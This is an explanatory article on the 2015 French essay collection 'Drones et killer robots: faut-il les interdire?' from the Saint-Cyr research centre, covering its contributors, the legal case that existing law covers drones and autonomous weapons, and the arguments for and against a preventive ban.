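# "Drones et killer robots: faut-il les interdire?" (2015), the Saint-Cyr book on banning autonomous weapons

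## What is the book, who wrote it, and what debate did it join?

*Drones et killer robots: faut-il les interdire?* ("Drones and killer robots: must we ban them?", 2015) is a French collection of essays on the law, ethics and technology of military and police robots. Ronan Doaré, Didier Danet and Gérard de Boisboissel edited it at the research centre of the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military schools in Brittany, where the French army trains its officers. Presses universitaires de Rennes published it in the series L'Univers des normes ("The world of norms"). The book has 267 pages, a preface by Renaud Champion and about twenty contributors, including officers, lawyers, engineers, philosophers and the then director of Human Rights Watch in France. The Fondation Saint-Cyr, which backs the schools' work, supported the book.

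The title covers two kinds of machine. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. People choose its targets and decide when it fires, often from thousands of kilometres away, and by 2015 the United States had been killing suspected militants this way for years. "Killer robot" is the campaigners' name for an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. French diplomats call it a *système d'armes létal autonome*, or SALA. The campaigners spoke of future weapons, and the argument was largely about whether those weapons were close enough to legislate for.

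The contributors do not claim to give a final answer, and according to the back cover, the book is meant only to help readers form an informed opinion. Danet is less neutral. In his introduction, he dismisses the fear that military robots operate in a legal vacuum as "inept", and he wrote one of the two chapters against a ban.

### The Saint-Cyr centre and its earlier books

The Centre de recherche de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan is the French army's only research centre. When it turned 25 in 2023, it had 43 permanent lecturer-researchers on secondment from universities, according to the magazine of the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan (2023). They teach officer cadets and research questions that the armed forces face, so the staff are mostly academics with a military employer and audience. In a 2011 answer to a member of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 86490*), the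 defence ministry said that the centre's three divisions (ethics, European security, and "global action and land forces") favoured problems useful to the army and to defence.

Danet, a lecturer in management, headed the land forces division. Doaré, a lawyer, later became the academy's director general of teaching and research, and signed a foreword to the Académie militaire de Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan's *Rapport d'activité 2023* (2023) under that title. Boisboissel, a research engineer, was still organising study days on military technology at the centre in 2024, including CReC Saint-Cyr's *Journée d'études* (2024) on AI and simulation.

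By 2015 the centre had already produced three books on military robots. *Les robots au coeur du champ de bataille* (Doaré and Hude, 2011) collected the papers of two Paris conferences, held in June and December 2010, on the ethics and law of the subject. *La guerre robotisée* ("Robotised war"; Danet, Hanon and Boisboissel, 2012) contained the proceedings of an international conference that Danet's division held at Coëtquidan in November 2011. It started from the premise that robots were already on the battlefield and that commanders and strategists had not yet properly taken them into account.

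The third book, *Robots on the battlefield* (Doaré, Danet and colleagues, 2014), was in English and reused chapters from *La guerre robotisée* and from a volume edited by Vaclav Krivanek and Alexandr Stefek. The US Army's Combat Studies Institute at Fort Leavenworth published it jointly with Saint-Cyr. Gott (2014), announcing it that January, recommended it to commanders, planners and national policy makers. Doaré and colleagues list subjects ranging from the organisation of army units to civil liberties and ethics, which overlap a good deal with those of the 2015 volume.

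None of the three earlier titles mentions a ban. That question came from outside the army, and it came quickly.

### The debate up to 2014

On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The report called on governments to adopt a preventive (or pre-emptive) ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning a ban before anyone built them. It argued that machines lack the human qualities that hold soldiers back from killing civilians, and that the law loses some of its power to deter if nobody can be held to account for what a machine does.

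Much of the debate concerns international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. It requires fighters to distinguish combatants from civilians (the rule of distinction) and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain (the rule of proportionality). People disagreed from the start about whether a machine could ever apply those rules.

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, coordinated by Human Rights Watch. The same month Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, completed his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". He called for national moratoria on certain activities, such as development and deployment, rather than a ban, while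 a high-level panel worked out a policy. He also set out the vocabulary that later discussions have used. The definition of an autonomous weapon given above is essentially his, and he noted that both the US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch accepted it, so the two sides meant roughly the same thing by the term.

The report also sorts weapons by the human's role. A drone has a human *in* the loop, who decides whether to use force. With a human *on* the loop, the machine decides, but a person watches and can override it. With humans *out of* the loop, the machine attacks without a human deciding or supervising. Heyns was sceptical about the second category because a robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information that the supervisor cannot practically access, which in effect puts the supervisor out of the loop.

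He wanted to act early because aeroplanes and drones had both entered war as surveillance tools, with their offensive use ruled out, and those intentions were abandoned once the military advantage became clear. In the introduction to the Saint-Cyr book, Danet takes nearly the opposite view of timing. He argues that the robots in service are remote-controlled and will stay so for a good while, so there is no emergency, and a hasty rule would only add to the rules that nobody obeys.

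Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013. In the statement that Lawfare reproduced, he distinguished his subject from drones, which "still have a 'human in the loop'". States had never before discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to the campaign group Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* counts twenty countries, including France, that spoke for up to three minutes each.

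The discussion then moved to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons and whose members decide by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, the treaty's 117 states parties agreed in November 2013 to hold a meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons. The meeting took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and Danet cites it as a sign that the debate had become institutional.

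France, meanwhile, was having its own debate, mainly about drones. In 2013 the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou published *Théorie du drone*, a hostile and widely read study of drone warfare. Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, who would write a chapter of the Saint-Cyr book, responded that December with a review, *Idéologie du drone* (La Vie des idées, 2013). He granted that Chamayou was erudite and sometimes brilliant, but thought the book was meant more to stir indignation than to explain. He also complained that opposing drones had become a reflex among people who knew nothing about them.

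Jeangène Vilmer had also been writing about robots. In a paper for the French Foreign Ministry, he discussed the American roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks a robot might behave more ethically than a soldier, and objected that judging proportionality requires interpretation, which machines are incapable of. His next article on the subject, *Terminator Ethics* (2014), is subtitled, in translation, "should we ban killer robots?", nearly the same question that appeared on the cover of the Saint-Cyr book a year later. *Terminator Ethics* traces the phrase "killer robots" to two academics, the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the political scientist Armin Krishnan, rather than to the campaign.

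### What the book contains

The book was sold in print for 18 euros, and no complete copy appears to be freely available online. (Doaré and colleagues' 2014 English volume is easier to get because it is online as a US government document.) Anyone can consult the back cover, Danet's introduction, which Theatrum Belli's *Drones et « killer robots »* reproduces in full, and *In times of remote-control war*, a long review by the lawyer and humanitarian specialist Philippe Ryfman that quotes several chapters with page numbers. For many of the other chapters, the only public information is a sentence or two of summary by Danet, who took a side in the debate.

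There are three parts.

| Part | Subject | Contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | History, uses and basic concepts | Océane Zubeldia (historian); Gérard de Boisboissel (research engineer, Saint-Cyr); Colonel Laurent Vidal; Stéphane Taillat (lecturer, Saint-Cyr); Catherine Tessier (researcher at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory); Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer (philosopher and jurist) |
| 2 | The law in force | Thierry Daups (academic lawyer); Ronan Doaré (lawyer, Saint-Cyr); Caroline Brandao (lawyer, Red Cross); Dominik Gerhold and Marion Vironda-Dubray (legal department, defence ministry); Commandant Christophe Masset; Sophie Vuilliet-Tavernier (CNIL, the French data protection authority) |
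| 3 | Whether and how to change the rules | Alexandre Mayol and Julie David (young academics from an École normale supérieure); Jean-Marie Fardeau (director, Human Rights Watch France); Éric Pomès (academic lawyer); Didier Danet (lecturer in management, Saint-Cyr); Dominique Lambert (philosopher and physicist); Thierry Pichevin (military engineer); George Lucas (professor of ethics, US Naval Academy) |

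The first part explains why armies want robots. Zubeldia recounts their history, which Danet traces to the remote-controlled machines of the Second World War. Boisboissel sets out the tactical gains: robots can multiply what a soldier does, or replace soldiers in dangerous, tedious or contaminated settings. Taillat examines the American targeted killing campaign, in which the drone is one tool of a wider strategy. Tessier defines autonomy, and Jeangène Vilmer argues for distinguishing drones from autonomous weapons. The second part reviews existing law, which its contributors think already covers most of the issues.

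In the third part, Fardeau argues for a preventive ban, and Pomès and Danet each reply. Mayol and David make more practical proposals. They want manufacturers to build risk prevention into every stage of design, and they suggest making robots traceable from the factory and registering them. Lambert, Pichevin and Lucas discuss ethics in the last three chapters. Danet summarizes them as arguing that technical and ethical thinking cannot proceed separately, and that designers must be able to put ethical principles into the machines themselves.

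The book was nearly finished when Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking issued their public warnings about AI around the turn of 2015. Danet responds to them in his short conclusion, and Ryfman quotes him as saying that the risk of a military robot emancipating itself from its operators is "nil".

Much of the book concerns domestic policing and surveillance, which its title doesn't mention. One French defence library's summary of the book mentions hardly anything else. The back cover lists sports events, border surveillance and the upkeep of railway and power equipment as new uses for drones. Vidal argues that robots would make internal security forces more effective. Masset, writing when unexplained drone flights over French nuclear power stations were front-page news, shows that detailed regulations already govern how soldiers and police fly drones. Vuilliet-Tavernier looks for a balance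 between public security and individual liberty. Commenting on her chapter, Danet says that machines able to collect, store and process ever more personal data call for their own protective rules. He is more open to new law here than he is on weapons.

### Reception

Ryfman, who reviewed the book some years later for the journal *Humanitarian Alternatives*, calls it one of the first major works in French on the subject and thinks it should become a milestone, but says that it "went relatively unnoticed". Other reviews are hard to find. The book may have drawn little attention partly because it is in French. Ryfman also observes that most publications on military robots are in English and that the debate tends to stay within military and legal circles. Danet did take his own argument to a wider public in a November 2015 column for the newspaper *Libération*, writing in the title that the law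 already has the Terminator in hand.

Ryfman praises the mixture of military and civilian authors but adds that the balance sometimes seems to favour the military. Danet's introduction supports this impression, since about ten of the 21 authors it names were officers, defence ministry lawyers or staff of a military academy. Danet presents only one of the 21, Fardeau, as arguing for a ban.

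## Why does the book treat drones and autonomous weapons separately, and does the law already cover them?

The first part of the book separates two arguments that public debate around 2015 often conflated, one about American drone strikes and one about machines that would select human targets on their own. In the introduction, which Theatrum Belli reproduces, Danet explains that existing drones and future "killer robots" raise different kinds of problem.

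### Drones and targeted killing

Drones are steered by people, so when a strike kills the wrong person, Danet looks for an operator's mistake or a policy that made the death likely. He thinks the policy matters more. He objects to the American campaign of targeted killing, which he argues would continue by other means if armed drones were banned.

Taillat agrees, seeing the drone as only one tool of a wider strategy. According to Ryfman's summary of the chapter, the drone changes how people perceive the war but not how it is fought.

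The figures for Pakistan support the view that drone use can be limited without banning the aircraft. Jeangène Vilmer (2015), in *Quand la France armera ses drones*, counts 122 American strikes there in 2010 and 22 in 2014. The United States still had its drones but used them less because, he says, it had come to see mass targeted killing as counterproductive. He also blames much of the controversy on "signature strikes", in which the CIA attacked groups of unidentified presumed militants because their behaviour looked suspicious. The CIA could have flown the same aircraft under a stricter targeting rule.

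But the article, which argues for arming France's own drones, also contains evidence that the tool shapes the policy. Jeangène Vilmer expects France to strike sparingly simply because it will have so few armed drones. France owned three Reapers, against ten for the Royal Air Force and a planned 346 for the US Air Force.

Jeangène Vilmer's account of the death of Ahmed Godane, the leader of the Somali armed group al-Shabaab, also suggests that France was willing to carry out drone strikes but lacked the aircraft. An American missile killed Godane in September 2014, thanks to French intelligence about his vehicle. Jeangène Vilmer writes that France's foreign intelligence service would have carried out the strike itself if it had been able to operate an armed drone from Djibouti.

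Armed drones also make a strike cheaper, since nobody has to send a crewed jet or keep a rescue team ready for its pilot. They can watch one place for hours, which probably made signature strikes practical on such a scale. Danet is right that a ban on armed drones wouldn't end targeted killing, because jets and cruise missiles can do it too. But a ban might well make targeted killing rarer, and his argument leaves out that possibility.

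It is harder to say whether fewer armed drones would mean fewer civilian deaths. Jeangène Vilmer describes French forces who found a target's vehicle in open desert but had to wait for a fighter jet, which arrived when the vehicle was already in a town.

### Remotely operated, automated, autonomous

Danet set out his categories most clearly two years after the book, in an article for the *Revue de la gendarmerie nationale*'s *Le droit des robots* (2017). He points out that robots that kill already exist and that there are two kinds.

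Some of these machines are remotely operated. A crew flies the American Reaper from a distance, under a chain of command that decides on targets and firing. For Danet, the only difference from an ordinary warplane is where the crew sits, so the same law applies. He puts the Remotec Andros in the same category. Dallas police used this remote-controlled robot in July 2016 to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers.

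Others are automated, which means they carry out instructions and have no discretion. His example is the anti-missile system on some warships, which fires at any object with the characteristics of an anti-ship missile, much faster than a sailor could. People define those characteristics, switch the system on and can interrupt it.

An autonomous weapon would decide for itself in situations nobody had specified in advance. In 2017 Danet said that no such machine existed.

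The scheme is useful, but Danet applies it a little too loosely. He says that a human remains "in the loop" of the ship's system because humans designed its sequence of actions and control its use. In the terms Heyns set out in 2013, the human is at best *on* the loop, since nobody approves each shot. *Terminator Ethics* identifies the same problem in British policy: if programming counts as human control, then a weapon programmed by a human is under human control even when it acts with no supervision at all.

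The distinction between automated and autonomous weapons is also less clear than Danet's argument requires. Jeangène Vilmer compares the US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, to a drinks machine because a given signal always produces the same action. But he sees a continuum between the two categories, with no indisputable dividing line. The same weapon may fire automatically but move autonomously.

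### Tessier's account of autonomy

According to Danet, Catherine Tessier's chapter defines autonomy rigorously and sets out how far it could develop. She later co-wrote *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* with an AI researcher and a philosopher (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018). That paper defines autonomy as a machine's capability to function independently of any other agent, human or machine, while behaving in non-trivial ways in complex, changing and unpredictable environments.

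They then show that "autonomous weapon" has several meanings. People use it for a machine that reacts to a preset signal, one that adjusts its path towards a target it has recognised, or one that searches an area for a preset target. Some definitions would include a laser-guided missile that locks on to its target. The US Defense Department's definition, which they quote in full, also covers supervised systems like the ship's gun, because it expressly includes weapons that a human can override.

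They advise asking which functions people have handed over to software, and within what limits. Navigation has been automatic for decades and worries hardly anyone. Identifying and selecting targets is the sensitive part. The existing weapons they describe compare radar signals or images with a database of "signatures". This works for large objects such as tanks, radars and missile batteries, but the software can't tell whether civilians are standing next to the tank.

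They argue that autonomous weapons would introduce a new way of designating a target. For centuries soldiers aimed at a particular thing, but with an autonomous weapon, somebody writes a rule in advance and the machine attacks whatever fits it.

Ganascia and colleagues say that to act lawfully against complex targets, a machine would need a mathematical description of the situations it might meet and the actions open to it. It would have to recognise those situations from its sensors and assess whether each action respected humanitarian law, including the principles of distinction and proportionality. They doubt that anyone can turn those principles into objective criteria. They add that if people can't tell from a photograph which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, no machine will learn to do so from the same photograph.

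In 2018 they expected such difficulties to delay autonomous weapons, perhaps indefinitely. The demand for a mathematical description is now outdated, because modern vision systems learn from examples without one. The photograph argument holds up better, since it concerns information that isn't in the picture. But neither argument is a reason to think that nobody will deploy a weapon without these abilities. An army could already do so, though it would break the law more often.

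### Why not one set of rules for both?

According to Danet's summary, Jeangène Vilmer argues in his chapter that remote-controlled and autonomous machines raise fundamentally different questions, and that treating them the same in law would run into serious obstacles in court. A court examining a drone strike can ask what the crew knew and who gave the order, but with an autonomous weapon it would have to ask what people could foresee when they switched the machine on.

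*Terminator Ethics* adds a political reason for separating drones from autonomous weapons. It argues that campaigners like the phrase "killer robots" because it is vague enough to cover mines, missiles and armed drones as well. The paper calls the resulting confusion disinformation. It is almost as critical of governments, some of which define autonomous weapons so narrowly that the definition covers nothing they would ever want to build.

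The separation makes sense, but it works better for ways of using a machine than for machines themselves. Jeangène Vilmer himself expects these systems to switch between modes, with an operator steering, only supervising, or doing neither. The same aircraft could therefore be an armed drone at one time and an autonomous weapon at another. That is a good reason to examine what people and technology each do throughout the chain of decision, as the French strategic studies institute FMES (2025) recommends. FMES finds the debate too concentrated on fully autonomous weapons and wants to extend it to other systems.

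### The "no legal vacuum" argument

Danet's favourite example is the car. Articles 1382 and following of the French civil code, which oblige people to repair the damage they cause, date from 1804, yet judges applied them to road accidents. He concludes that robots, like cars, will not develop in a legal vacuum. He concedes that it can be hard to divide liability among several parties when a robot injures a bystander, but says the same of medical negligence and industrial accidents. The civil lawyer Nevejans (2017), in *Comment protéger l'homme face aux robots ?*, likewise holds that existing legal tools protect people against robots that endanger their health or safety.

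The history of the car also contains a warning for Danet. In 1985 France passed a special statute on traffic accidents, the loi Badinter, to make it easier for victims to get compensation. Existing articles of law already covered these accidents, but Parliament decided they weren't good enough.

Doaré's chapter deals with public law and with liability for faults and accidents. Gerhold and Vironda-Dubray, the defence ministry lawyers, set out the military's obligations under humanitarian law, and Danet concludes from their account that most of the useful answers are already within reach. Brandao, the Red Cross lawyer, denies that there is any "legal vacuum in the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons". She says new technologies must conform to the law, even if some challenges call for complementary rules.

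Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires a state to check that a new weapon is lawful before using it. Jeangène Vilmer relies heavily on this rule, arguing that a weapon that couldn't comply with humanitarian law would never enter service. The rule doesn't guarantee this, because each state reviews its own weapons and no outside body checks the result.

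Daups urges legislators to act cautiously, for fear of damaging a legal structure that can largely accommodate robots. Two years later, in an article in the Revue de la gendarmerie nationale, he insists that a robot is property, like a fork, but proposes a good deal of new law for it. French law makes the keeper of a thing liable for the harm it does. Daups would split the role between a "material" keeper, who uses the machine, and "immaterial" keepers, who produced its intelligence. The law would presume the immaterial keepers liable unless they proved otherwise, and victims would have free access to the evidence. He also wants a constitutional charter on robotics. He admits that his scheme for the two keepers may not match current law, which makes it hard to cite him in support of the view that current law is enough.

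### A case: the frigate and the aeroplane

"No legal vacuum" can mean that some rule always applies, which Danet's examples establish. It can also mean that the rules leave somebody answerable, which is a stronger claim. An invented case helps test it. Suppose a French frigate at war has its anti-missile system switched on, and the system mistakes a small civilian aircraft for a missile and shoots it down, killing everyone on board.

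The captain is the obvious person to start with. Humanitarian law obliges commanders to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and a captain who left the system in automatic mode under a known air route may have broken that duty. But the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and the captain meant to hit a missile. A prosecutor might still try a charge of causing death by negligence. *Terminator Ethics* also mentions the doctrine of superior responsibility, under which commanders answer for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. It fits badly here because a gun can't commit a crime.

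Jeangène Vilmer also lists the designer, the programmer and the manufacturer among those who could face criminal charges. A court would need to find one of them at fault, for instance for setting the missile's "characteristics" so broadly that a light aircraft matched them. The families could also sue the manufacturer for a defective product. Nevejans, writing about civilian robots in the Revue de la gendarmerie nationale, thinks the 1985 European directive on defective products could cover a robot with inadequate warnings or safety systems. A 2024 directive replaces it for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer would presumably argue that the navy chose the settings.

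That leaves the French state, which is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, but the victims' government would normally bring the claim. Families who sued in France would face the 2010 Touax ruling, in which the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, held that military operations by their nature do not make the state liable unless a statute says so.

IRSEM (2025), the defence ministry's strategic research institute, notes that the legal regime also depends on whether the army is fighting, keeping public order or helping after a disaster. It reviews the possible ways to seek redress for harm done by army ground robots, from the state or from individuals, under international and domestic law.

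The law applies at every step of the frigate case, but the families may still get nothing. Danet fairly replies that human decisions can also go unpunished. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Nobody stood trial, and the United States later paid compensation without admitting liability. Most of the accountability gap in the frigate case comes from the law of war and would exist without the automation.

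The reply works less well if the frigate's system is autonomous and nobody specified what it would treat as a missile. Nevejans, who rejects any special status for robots, accepts that the origin of the harm may be harder to find when a machine has learned by itself. She describes criminal liability as very difficult, since it is unclear what the offence was, who committed it, and how anyone would prove intent or causation. Fabrice Lorvo, a lawyer writing in the same issue, thinks that autonomous robots fit neither the category of things nor that of people and need their own legislation. Human Rights Watch (2018) argues that using them as weapons would make it impossible to establish clear responsibility for a crime. A report from EGE, the French school of economic warfare, also leaves open who would answer for a war crime, and recommends that French doctrine settle the chain of responsibility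 in advance instead of leaving it to a judge.

The book's legal argument is therefore strongest for the machines that existed in 2015 and weakest for those that the campaigners wanted to ban.

### Is Brandao too optimistic?

Ryfman finds her view "exaggeratedly optimistic, because it is institutional", though understandable in a lawyer from the Red Cross movement. This remark is about her employer and doesn't identify a situation that the law fails to cover.

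The best defence of her view is that nearly everyone, including her opponents, agrees that humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. According to *Terminator Ethics*, the states at the Geneva meeting of May 2014 made respect for that law a condition of using autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, on the other side, objects that the weapons couldn't comply with distinction and proportionality, which makes sense as an objection only if those rules already apply.

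Ryfman's argument would have been stronger if he had asked about enforcement. Even if Brandao is right that humanitarian law governs every autonomous weapon, the frigate's victims may still find nobody to hold to account. She allows for complementary rules, which suggests that she saw some of the difficulty.

### Traceability, registration and legal personality

Mayol and David propose safer design, traceability and registration, which would address part of the problem. They also want to define each party's responsibilities more clearly.

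In the frigate case, a register would identify the system and its owner, and a manufacturing record would show who supplied which part. These records would help most where several companies blame one another, but they wouldn't explain why the system fired. To find that out, investigators would need something like the black box Lorvo proposes, which would record a robot's actions and the logic behind its decisions. They would also need the exact version of the software, since an update can change a weapon's behaviour without changing its registration number. A navy might refuse to release any of this to the victims, despite what Daups says about free access to evidence.

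Mayol and David do not want to make the robot itself liable. Danet credits them with showing the hazards of giving legal personality to something the law treats as an object. In February 2017, the European Parliament nevertheless asked the Commission to consider a specific legal personality for robots. Nevejans ridiculed the idea, asking whether a farm robot could then demand holidays, or a robot in a dangerous area refuse to advance. Lorvo objects on practical grounds that someone has to pay the victim and robots have no money.

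## Should autonomous weapons be banned? The book's case for and against

Even if existing law covers autonomous weapons, states could still forbid them before anyone fields them. Fardeau, of Human Rights Watch, calls for such a ban in the third part of the book, where Pomès and Danet answer him. Jeangène Vilmer had published his own case against a ban a few months earlier.

### Fardeau's four reasons

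Ryfman lists four reasons for a ban from Fardeau's chapter: the weapons could not comply with humanitarian law, they would lack human emotions, they would make war easier, and nobody would be accountable for the harm they did. Human Rights Watch's own reports develop each point.

On the law, Human Rights Watch's *Plaidoyer contre les robots tueurs* (2016) argues that telling a fighter from a civilian often means judging intentions from a tone of voice, a facial expression or a posture. Many fighters wear no uniform, and a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the usual test is whether a reasonable commander would have launched the attack in the circumstances at the time. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has to decide in advance, relying on the manufacturer's predictions of its behavior.

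The 2016 report also makes the outdated assumption that people program every response in advance. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) draws better evidence from software that already suggests targets to human officers. Some of this software locates people through their mobile phones, although phone masts give only a rough position and can't show who is holding the phone. An autonomous weapon could rely on the same data with nobody to question it. This is a good reason to distrust such weapons today, but it doesn't prove that they could never comply.

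Fardeau argues that compassion holds soldiers back. Human Rights Watch cites a former US Army Ranger who found that many soldiers would die before overcoming their resistance to killing. Jeangène Vilmer accepts in *Terminator Ethics* that a soldier may refuse a criminal order that a machine would carry out. But machines feel no fear, hatred or desire for revenge, and those feelings cause war crimes. He concludes that the argument about emotions supports both sides. That seems right for ordinary combat, but less so when a government wants to fire on its own citizens and needs people willing to do it.

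Human Rights Watch now also objects that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so killing with one violates the victim's dignity even if the machine never makes a mistake. Jeangène Vilmer thinks this assumes what it needs to prove. He challenged the philosopher Robert Sparrow on it at a conference in 2014, and reports that Sparrow had to rank the bombing of Hiroshima as more respectful of its victims' dignity than any robot's strike, because the bomber had a pilot. The example is effective in debate, but people can think dignity matters without thinking that it outweighs a hundred thousand deaths.

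One argument for a ban is that autonomous weapons make war easier, because a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may fight more readily. The Dutch peace organisation PAX imagines governments sending robots to avoid a vote in parliament. *Terminator Ethics* replies that robots will assist soldiers, not replace them, and that armies will move people from the front to programming jobs. This reply is rather weak, because moving people away from the front would make it easier to win public support for a war. Danet's side could more plausibly say that cruise missiles and armed drones have already made war easier, and that autonomy would add little. Human Rights Watch (2024) also fears an arms race and the spread of the weapons to armed groups.

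The frigate case has already shown that a victim's family may find nobody to hold responsible. Human Rights Watch adds that American law largely shields arms manufacturers who build to the government's specifications. A fund that paid victims without proof of fault would help them, but it wouldn't establish blame or deter anyone.

These four reasons might justify strict limits, but Fardeau wants an early ban, which needs a further argument. Human Rights Watch draws one from the history of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Armies used them in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006, although their defenders had said that an army could fire them at a military target in an empty desert. The organisation expects the same to happen with autonomous weapons once armies have them. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch also argued that the more countries invest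 in the technology, the harder it becomes to persuade them to give it up (Common Dreams, 2012).

### Danet's reply

According to Ryfman, Danet writes in his chapter that the proposed ban is a "road to hell paved with good intentions". Danet says that killer robots do not exist and that lawyers should not confuse law with science fiction.

Danet made the argument more fully in "Hawking ou Montesquieu", his 2017 article in the Revue de la gendarmerie nationale. It draws on two maxims from the eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu: that one should change laws only with a trembling hand, and that useless laws weaken necessary ones. Danet considers a ban useless because the law already covers the armed robots in service, and the autonomous ones are hypothetical. He also thinks a ban would do damage, because governments, armies, manufacturers and campaigners need to know what is allowed, and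 banning something nobody can define would make rules that work less clear.

Fardeau asked for a *preventive* ban, so the claim that the weapon doesn't exist is a weak objection to it. States set a precedent in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them, as Jeangène Vilmer acknowledges.

Danet also uses a very demanding definition of autonomy. In the introduction that Theatrum Belli reproduces, he describes it as the human faculty of acting by one's own law, and then asks whether "killer robots" have it. They clearly don't, but the campaigners use the much plainer definition that Heyns gave in 2013. Jeangène Vilmer, who opposes the ban, separates the two ideas in *Terminator Ethics*, where he says a weapon's autonomy is "functional" and has nothing to do with free will.

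### Can anyone define the weapon?

In an article in the Revue de la gendarmerie nationale, Danet attacks three attempts at a definition. He attributes one to the British campaign group Article 36. By his account, the group considers a machine autonomous if it acts without direct human control or supervision, can operate in an unstructured environment, and has a variety of sensors. He objects that the terms "unstructured environment" and "variety of sensors" would be useless to a court.

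He is right about that, but the passage he quotes in his footnote only describes how engineers use the word "autonomous", with a self-driving car as the example, and doesn't read like a draft for a treaty.

Danet then criticises "meaningful human control", the campaigners' test for an acceptable weapon, which requires people to keep real control over the choice of target and the use of force. He argues that the phrase has no meaning, as some states had pointed out, and that it could apply equally to remotely operated and automated weapons, which would extend the discussion to nearly every system in service.

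The phrase does have some content. *Terminator Ethics* gives the usual example of control that is *not* meaningful: an operator who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else. To exercise real control, the operator would need information about the target, the context and the likely effects. Campaigners have become more specific since. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) welcomes a list of components in the text that states were then discussing in Geneva. It includes:

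- a responsible chain of command;
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- a guarantee that only a human can change the targets or the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon.

An investigator could check most of the items on this list. The list doesn't settle how large an area or how long a duration is too much, so Danet could still complain that it is vague. But the existing law he defends is vague too, since nobody has ever fixed the number of civilian deaths that makes an attack "excessive", and armies apply the proportionality rule anyway. Jeangène Vilmer notices the similarity with the concepts of just war theory and infers that states will never agree on what the phrase means. This prediction about diplomacy doesn't show that the phrase is meaningless.

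Danet's complaint about breadth holds up better. Human Rights Watch now wants a treaty that covers every weapon that selects and attacks targets on the basis of sensors, including missile defences such as the American Phalanx and the Israeli Iron Dome. The treaty would ban only weapons that operate without meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and regulate the others. The organisation chose this broad scope so that no dangerous type would escape examination. It is more flexible about wording. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), it accepts "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as an alternative to "meaningful human control", provided the treaty forbids weapons that inherently lack it.

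The third definition comes from a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of technology. Stephen Hawking was among the first to sign. As Danet quotes it, the letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Danet calls such proposals "nests of litigation" and objects that this one adds a second unclear test, the weapon's purpose, to the test of human control.

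He is largely right on this point, because an anti-aircraft battery that defends a city may also protect an armoured column invading a neighbour. The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons does fit how armies behaved in 2014. According to *Terminator Ethics*, states accepted lethal weapons that fire under mere supervision only for defence, and only against objects. But a ban would need to specify which machines it covers, and "offensive" mostly describes how they are used.

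In a footnote, Danet cites France's definition of an autonomous weapon without criticising it. Under this definition, the weapon must be able to move freely on land, in the air or at sea, in surroundings not entirely known in advance. It must also target and fire a lethal munition without any human intervention, approval or supervision.

This wording is clearer than the letter's, but much narrower. It covers only weapons that move, so it would exclude a fixed sentry gun like the one Samsung built for the border between the two Koreas, however autonomously it fired. It would also exclude any weapon with a supervisor, even if the supervisor had only half a second to react. And "surroundings not entirely known in advance" is hardly more precise than the "unstructured environment" that Danet dismisses. If he accepts the French wording, the weapon can be defined, and the disagreement is about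 how many weapons the definition should cover.

### Danet's dilemma and the case it leaves out

Danet thinks the campaign for a ban draws on two incompatible fears. Hawking and his co-signatories worry that machines will surpass humans, while the NGOs worry that machines will always be too crude to recognise a civilian. He answers both with a dilemma.

Danet argues that a ban is unnecessary whether AI stays weak or becomes strong. If AI stays too weak for real autonomy, weapons will remain remotely operated or automated, people will control them, and the law already applies. If AI becomes so strong that machines more intelligent than soldiers fill the battlefield, Danet sees no reason why they couldn't learn the legal and ethical rules that armies teach to humans. They would also follow those rules better than humans do, because they don't feel fatigue, fear or hatred.

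Danet's dilemma doesn't account for the possibility that an army will deploy a machine before it is good at the job. For example, a small armed drone might search a valley for people carrying rifles and attack them without human approval. It might recognise rifles fairly well but be too crude to apply the law, because it can't tell an insurgent from a shepherd guarding his flock. Human Rights Watch has been describing this kind of weapon since 2012.

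The two fears are compatible because a machine may be far better than any soldier at spotting tanks but far worse at recognizing that a man beside the tank is trying to surrender.

Danet could reply that the drone is automated, since people chose "carrying a rifle" as the trigger, and that a ban would be redundant because existing law already forbids using it in that valley. A commander who released it there, knowing that it couldn't tell shepherds from insurgents, would be launching an indiscriminate attack. The legal review before the weapon entered service should also have caught the problem.

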